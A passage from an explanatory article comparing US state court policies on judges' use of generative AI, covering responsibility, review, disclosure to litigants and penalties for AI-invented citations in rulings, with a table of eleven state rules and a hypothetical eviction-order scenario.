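The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* quotes Grassley arguing that judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind people. He was questioning two federal judges, Neals and Wingate, about their rulings, but his argument applies equally well to a state judge who can evict a tenant. Hinchey's bill would not hold judges to that higher standard. A judge who carelessly cited one invented case in an order would not be guilty of misconduct under the bill, even though a New York court can fine someone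 without a lawyer for carelessly citing the same case.

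## How state policies compare on responsibility, disclosure and review

Hinchey's bill would give New York a stated penalty for judges who recklessly sign orders containing invented legal authority. Most state court policies on AI have no such penalty. Nearly all of them call for a person to check what the AI produces, but they differ on who should do it. None of the eleven generative AI policies in the table below clearly requires judges to tell the parties that AI helped prepare a ruling.

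The texts also differ in legal force. California's is partly a binding rule, while Michigan's is an ethics committee's advice. "None found" means that neither the text nor published descriptions of it mention such a requirement. The last row, Wisconsin's rule from *Loomis*, covers risk scores, not generative AI.

| State | Who answers | Permitted tasks | Approved tools | Required checking | Telling the judge or court | Telling the parties | Stated consequences |
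|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (2025) | Judge | Any legal and ethical use | No list | Thorough review | None found | Not required | None for judges |
| California (2025) | Judge, under the ethics code | Each court decides; few limits on judges deciding cases | Each court decides | Reasonable steps to verify and correct | None statewide | Judges should consider it; a 2026 law may add to this | None found |
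| New York (2025) | Judge | Help with drafting, with a warning about legal writing and research | Statewide list | Thorough review and correction | None, but the software keeps logs | Not required | None found |
| Pennsylvania (2025) | Whoever uses the output | Summaries, memos, preliminary research and others | Court leadership approves | Review for accuracy, completeness and bias | Tracking recommended | Not currently required | A breach may violate the competence rule |
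| Delaware (2024) | Whoever uses the tool | No list, but no delegating decisions | Administrative Office approves | User must ensure accuracy | None found | None found | None found |
| Utah (2023) | Whoever uses the tool | Research, drafts, teaching materials, readability tests | Three named chatbots | Thorough review by a judicial officer | Staff must tell their judge | None found | None found |
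| New Jersey (2024) | Not stated | "Select purposes", such as organising information | Judiciary assesses tools | None stated for users | None found | "Appropriate" disclosure, undefined | None found |
| Connecticut (2024) | Whoever uses the tool | No list found | Impact assessments | Review for accuracy and completeness | None found | Only where the law requires it | None found |
| Rhode Island (2026) | Judge, under the ethics code | Consulting AI, but never relying on it for orders | No list | Careful review | Each court or judge decides | None found | AI errors may lose good-faith protection |
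| West Virginia (2023) | Judge | Research; drafting with "extreme caution"; never the outcome | No list | Draft must be "error free" | None found | None found | Possible ethics charges |
| Michigan (2023) | Judge | Informing a decision, not making it | No list | "Reasonable steps" | None found | None found | None found |
| Wisconsin, risk scores (2016) | Judge | Considering a score, but not to decide on prison or its length | COMPAS, from the corrections department | Judge must give independent reasons | Score is in the pre-sentence report | Yes, with written cautions | Appeals court may vacate the sentence |

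Of the rules compared here, only Wisconsin's guarantees that a party will learn about the software before the judge rules, and the corrections department gives that notice rather than the judge. Some states' AI rules barely address rulings. The Arkansas Supreme Court (2025), for example, adopted an administrative order that December on the use of generative AI with confidential court data.

### The judge or the user

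Delaware, Utah and Connecticut make the person who uses the AI responsible for its output, and that person is not always the judge. If a law clerk has a chatbot draft an order, under these policies the clerk has the first duty to check it, though the judge still answers for the signed order under the code of judicial conduct. Morris reports that Indiana's AI governance committee instead saw local judges as responsible for managing their staff's use of AI and for the accuracy of what the tools produce.

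The Delaware Judicial Branch's *Interim Policy on the Use of GenAI by Judicial Officers* is two pages long. Browning explains that the state's supreme court kept it short because technical details could be out of date within days. Unlike New York's policy, Delaware's covers interns, externs and volunteers by name. They may use only tools that the Administrative Office has approved, should be trained first, and may not delegate decisions to the tools.

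Delaware's policy has a gap for personal devices. It applies to official work done "on State Technology Resources", such as court computers. It bans unapproved chatbots on that equipment and bans entering nonpublic information into them at all. But an intern who asks ChatGPT a general legal question on a personal phone may not be violating the policy, and the answer could still end up in a draft order.

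Utah deals better with the risk that a judge won't know AI wrote a draft. Its October 2023 rules require staff to tell their judge before using generative AI, and a judicial officer must then review any case-related output thoroughly. The rules remain on the National Center for State Courts' list of court AI policies. If the federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had had such a rule, and their staff had obeyed it, both judges would have known to check the drafts more closely.

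Utah permits drafting with AI only within narrow limits. Browning notes that users may not enter anything that could identify a case, or share any document filed in one, even if the document is public. A clerk could ask for a general paragraph on notice periods in eviction cases, but could hardly get a usable order without describing the case. The approved list names Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in February 2024, and old versions of ChatGPT, so someone who followed it literally would have very little left to use.

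### Pennsylvania and New Jersey

Pennsylvania's policy came later. The state Unified Judicial System's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* describes how a committee with judges from every level of court compared other states' policies before recommending one, which took effect in December 2025. LLRX's *Courts Adapt to the Challenges of Generative AI* (2025) lists the permitted uses, including summarising documents, drafting memos, preliminary legal research and helping people without lawyers. Confidential material may go only into "secured" tools that guarantee privacy.

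Under the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's policy, judges and staff may be required to disclose AI use in their work, but nobody has imposed that requirement yet. The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board doesn't explain whether the disclosure would go to the parties, the public or a supervisor. The recipient matters because a court administrator can check whether the tool was approved, but only the parties are likely to check whether the order is right.

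The board also told judges to let staff use AI only as far as the judge can provide "sufficient oversight". This is sensible but inconvenient. On a strict reading, a judge with 60 cases a day and no clerk should use AI least because they have the least time to check it, even though they would benefit most from it.

The New Jersey Judiciary's (2024) one-and-a-half-page statement of principles is vaguer. Judges and their staff may use AI only for "select purposes", such as gathering and organising information at an early stage. The judiciary promises to monitor its tools for bias and to use AI with "appropriate requirements of disclosure", but doesn't say what those requirements are. Browning calls the statement long on good intentions and short on detail. The judiciary still lists it among its current AI policies.

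New Jersey's courts have built their own AI tool. NJSBA's *Judiciary Showcases Internal AI Tool to Improve Court Services* (2025) reports that it would let judges summarise transcripts and long briefs. "Do we rely upon the result? No, we are still judges," said Michael Blee, the courts' acting administrative director, who added that it could make their work more efficient. Gaining that efficiency without relying on the tool is hard, because judges save little time unless they read the summary instead of the whole transcript, and then they are relying on the tool's choice of what to leave out.

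### Rhode Island on good-faith mistakes

In June 2026, the Rhode Island Supreme Court adopted advisory guidelines for lawyers and judges in *In re Amendments to Article V, Rule 1.1* (2026). The guidelines are the newest policy in the table and go further than the others in addressing the consequences of AI errors, though they have no legal force. Rhode Island's code, like Illinois's, has a comment excusing good-faith errors of fact or law. The court warned that this comment may not cover an error caused by faulty AI output or by a judge's lack of training in AI.

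If Rhode Island's disciplinary authorities adopted this view, a judge who honestly failed to check one AI-written citation could face a complaint, while a judge who misread a real case would not. Hinchey's bill would require at least recklessness. Treating the two judges differently is defensible, because anyone can look up a citation, while misreading a precedent is an ordinary risk of judging. But the word "may" leaves judges unsure what to expect.

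The guidelines are less helpful on drafting. Judges may "consult or review" AI content when writing orders but should never rely on it and must make sure it never influences a conclusion, which leaves them no reason to consult it.

Rhode Island also treats lawyers and judges differently on disclosure. A lawyer must tell a client about AI use if the client asks, but the guidelines give litigants no similar right to an answer from the judge.

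### National guidance

State courts can also draw on national guidance. *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025), from the Thomson Reuters Institute/National Center for State Courts AI Policy Consortium, sorts AI uses by risk. It classes drafting an opinion as moderate risk, so a person must verify the citations and the quality of the work. Uses that may affect someone's rights, such as predicting reoffending, are classed as high risk and need meaningful human review and a human decision. It classes automating decisions about incarceration, housing or family relations as unacceptable.

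A ruling can fit more than one of these categories. A draft order evicting a tenant is a moderate risk because it is a draft opinion, and a high risk because it affects her rights. The classification matters because the consortium calls for openness mainly about high-risk tools, and even then it asks courts to disclose AI assistance only "when appropriate". A passage on plagiarism sets a much stricter standard, under which judges and staff should cite AI output as they would any other source, typically including the prompt. A judge who did this would disclose more than any state in the table clearly requires.

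Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* reproduces guidelines for state and federal judges, adapted from a 2025 article by Judge Herbert Dixon and colleagues. The guidelines hold judges solely responsible for their decisions and require a person to verify every AI output. They warn that a judge who takes information or advice from AI risks relying on something the parties had no chance to rebut, but they don't recommend telling the parties about AI use. They note only that local rules may require disclosure.

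The two documents differ on record-keeping. The consortium wants courts to keep detailed records of what they use AI for, while the guidelines suggest that judges consider whether to keep their prompt history or delete it after each session. Deleting it protects confidential information but may destroy the only evidence of where a stray fact came from.

The Conference of State Court Administrators has also published a policy paper, *Generative AI & the Future of the Courts*. The National Center for State Courts says it covers how courts can lead in responsible adoption, ethical oversight and governance.

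### Does any state make judges tell the parties?

California came closest to requiring judges to disclose AI use. In June 2026 Senator Umberg amended SB 574, a bill about AI use by lawyers and arbitrators, to also cover judges. The amendment would have required judicial officers in civil and criminal cases to disclose whether they, or anyone else who researched or drafted a ruling, had relied on generative AI, according to the Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee*. This seems to include a lawyer who wrote a proposed order, in which case the judge would have had to ask that lawyer about AI use before signing it.

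The disclosure duty for judges may have lasted less than two weeks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 1 July, describes an agreed amendment that would replace it with a requirement that the Judicial Council revisit Standard 10.80, its guidance for judges, every two years. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 574* (2026) on 30 September, but accounts of the final wording conflict. Captain Compliance, a vendor's blog, still described a disclosure duty for judges when the bill was awaiting signature. The committee's account is more reliable because it describes the specific change. If the blog is right, California is now the only state compared here with such a duty.

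Connecticut's policy tells judges and staff to cite AI use "where required by law" and supplies a standard statement, though they apparently have no occasion to use it. The statement names the tool, says whether it drafted, edited or translated the content, and declares that the content "has been reviewed and verified to be accurate and complete". This certification is the closest any of these policies comes to asking judges for what many courts require of filers. Denning, in *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*, quotes a Texas court that requires even people without lawyers to certify that a Texas lawyer has checked every AI contribution against traditional sources.

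### The case for telling the parties

One argument for disclosure is that it could help protect public trust. Browning thinks that judges' use of AI for research and drafting threatens public confidence, and that judges should respond by being open about it. The judges whom the National Center for State Courts interviewed in late 2025 also worried about public perception, and the center suggests considering disclosure as a way to help. Secrecy can look bad. The Los Angeles Superior Court is testing an AI clerk for judges, made by Learned Hand, and CalMatters warned in a headline that "you won't know if it's looking at your case". Still, a litigant might trust a labelled ruling less than an unlabelled one, and both sides are largely guessing about how people would react.

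A better argument for disclosure is that it gives the parties a chance to object, but that depends on when the judge discloses. If a judge tells both sides before ruling that she used AI to summarise the trial record, the tenant's lawyer can ask to see the summary, or at least remind her of the testimony that matters most. The same notice at the bottom of a signed order gives the tenant only a reason to ask for a correction. Many California judges already publish tentative rulings before a hearing, so they could give early notice by adding one sentence.

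Disclosure could also help on appeal, because a statement in the order becomes part of the record the higher court reads. Without that statement, a litigant who suspects that software decided the case has few ways to find out. Suing the judge is unlikely to help. ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification* reports that a Nevada federal court rejected such a claim in August 2026 because of judicial immunity.

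A litigant who knows that a judge used AI would still have to show on appeal that the order relied on an invented case, a fact from outside the record or some other error. Early notice could even hurt the litigant. If a judge announces that AI drafted a tentative ruling and the litigant says nothing, an appeals court might decide that the litigant forfeited any complaint about it. In California, Torres lost his argument about invented cases because his lawyer hadn't objected in time.

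### The case against

The most common objection to requiring disclosure, which task forces in Illinois and California both accepted, is that AI is built into ordinary research tools. Umberg's June amendment, for example, covered reliance on generative AI in "researching" a ruling, so one AI-written answer from a legal database could have triggered disclosure. Soon nearly every order would carry the same notice, and litigants would learn to ignore it. Limiting the duty to AI-written text would avoid most of this problem, but it would miss a judge who asked a chatbot which side should win and then wrote the order herself.

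Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. Judges need to be able to test ideas and change their minds in private. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court treated it as settled that nobody may question a judge about how she reached a decision. The Arizona Judicial Branch's *Arizona Code of Judicial Administration AI Governance Code* classifies draft orders, notes and memos as internal content not meant for public release. AI prompts seem very similar to this material. It is hard to see why a judge who may keep a clerk's first draft private should have to disclose a draft written by a chatbot.

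A short notice such as "AI drafted the procedural history" wouldn't reveal the judge's doubts to the parties. The risk is that the losing side will then ask for the prompts, and courts would have to refuse such requests consistently.

Disclosure may also discourage judges from using AI for useful work, or suggest that the judge did not decide the case. If a judge discloses that she used AI to fix her grammar, an election opponent might claim that AI decides her cases. This would hurt honest judges most, since a judge who hides AI use avoids such criticism unless someone notices an error. The problem also arises when disclosure is purely voluntary, and may be worse there, because under a compulsory rule a careful judge at least does not stand out from her colleagues.

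The case for disclosure seems weakest for legal research and strongest for findings of fact. Anyone can look up a case, whether a person or software found it. But an appeals court will normally defer to a finding about a witness, so that court and the parties have good reason to want to know if software wrote it. A rule covering only AI-drafted findings would not apply to research tools or grammar checkers, and it would not expose any prompts. None of the states in the table has adopted such a rule.

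### Judges who volunteered it

A few appellate judges have disclosed their AI use without any rule requiring it. After his opinion on trampolines and landscaping, Judge Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta used AI again in *United States v. Deleon* (2024). The court had to decide whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him, which would lengthen the sentence. Newsom asked three chatbots what the phrase meant, ten times each, to see how much the answers varied. He described this "mini-experiment" in a separate opinion agreeing with the court's result.

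In *Ross v. United States* (2025), a majority of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, the equivalent of a state supreme court, overturned an animal cruelty conviction over a dog left in a hot car, citing lack of evidence. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented. He thought the danger to the dog was common knowledge, and reported that he had asked ChatGPT and that its answer matched his view. Judge John Howard wrote separately about courts' use of AI.

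These opinions show that a judge can disclose AI use in detail without damaging the court. Readers can see the questions, try them on another model and decide how much weight to give the answers. Deahl's colleagues could also read his dissent and respond before the court published anything, a check that a trial judge working alone doesn't have.

But both judges had chosen cases in which disclosure was easy. They wrote separately, so their use of AI did not determine who won, and they wanted readers to notice it. They also asked AI only about the meaning of words and common knowledge, and did not have it write the ruling. We can infer little from their example about whether a busy trial judge would admit that a chatbot had drafted her custody findings.

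### One invented case in three states

Suppose a tenant asks a court to set aside an eviction judgment. After a hearing, the judge decides to refuse and tells her law clerk to write the order. The clerk has a chatbot draft it, and the draft relies on a case that doesn't exist.

In New Jersey, the clerk probably should not use AI to draft the order either. Drafting goes beyond gathering and organising information, so the best chance to prevent the error comes before the clerk starts using the tool. But the state's statement of principles lists those tasks only as examples, and a clerk could decide that a first draft is also preliminary. If he does, the statement does not specifically require anyone to check the result. A federal judge in New Jersey had banned AI drafting in his chambers, but an intern used ChatGPT anyway.

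In Delaware, a clerk may use an approved AI tool but, as the user, must make sure the draft is accurate. The clerk should therefore catch any invented case before the judge sees it. If the clerk is in a hurry and skips this check, the draft will look like any other they have written, and the judge may give it the light review that the clerk's work usually deserves.

In Utah, a clerk who uses AI must tell the judge, who must check that the law is accurate and properly applied. The judge is most likely to discover an invented case during this review, just before signing the ruling. This is the best of the three arrangements for catching the error, but it fails if the clerk doesn't disclose the AI use. A clerk who has also broken the rule against entering details of the case into the AI tool has some reason to keep quiet.

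If all these checks fail, the tenant receives a signed order, and none of the three states clearly gives her the right to know that AI wrote it. She can still look up the case, but she may not know how without a lawyer.

The result changes if the landlord's lawyer drafted the order. The lawyer is not court staff, so the rules in all three states on tools, tasks and telling the judge don't apply to him, and the judge may be the only person who checks his citations. California's SB 574 addresses this earlier step. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026), the version that passed the Assembly would bar any paper filed in court from containing a citation that a lawyer responsible for the paper has not personally read and verified. This would probably include a proposed order. No lawyer could honestly claim to have read the tenant's invented case, but one who hadn't tried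 to read it might still file the order.
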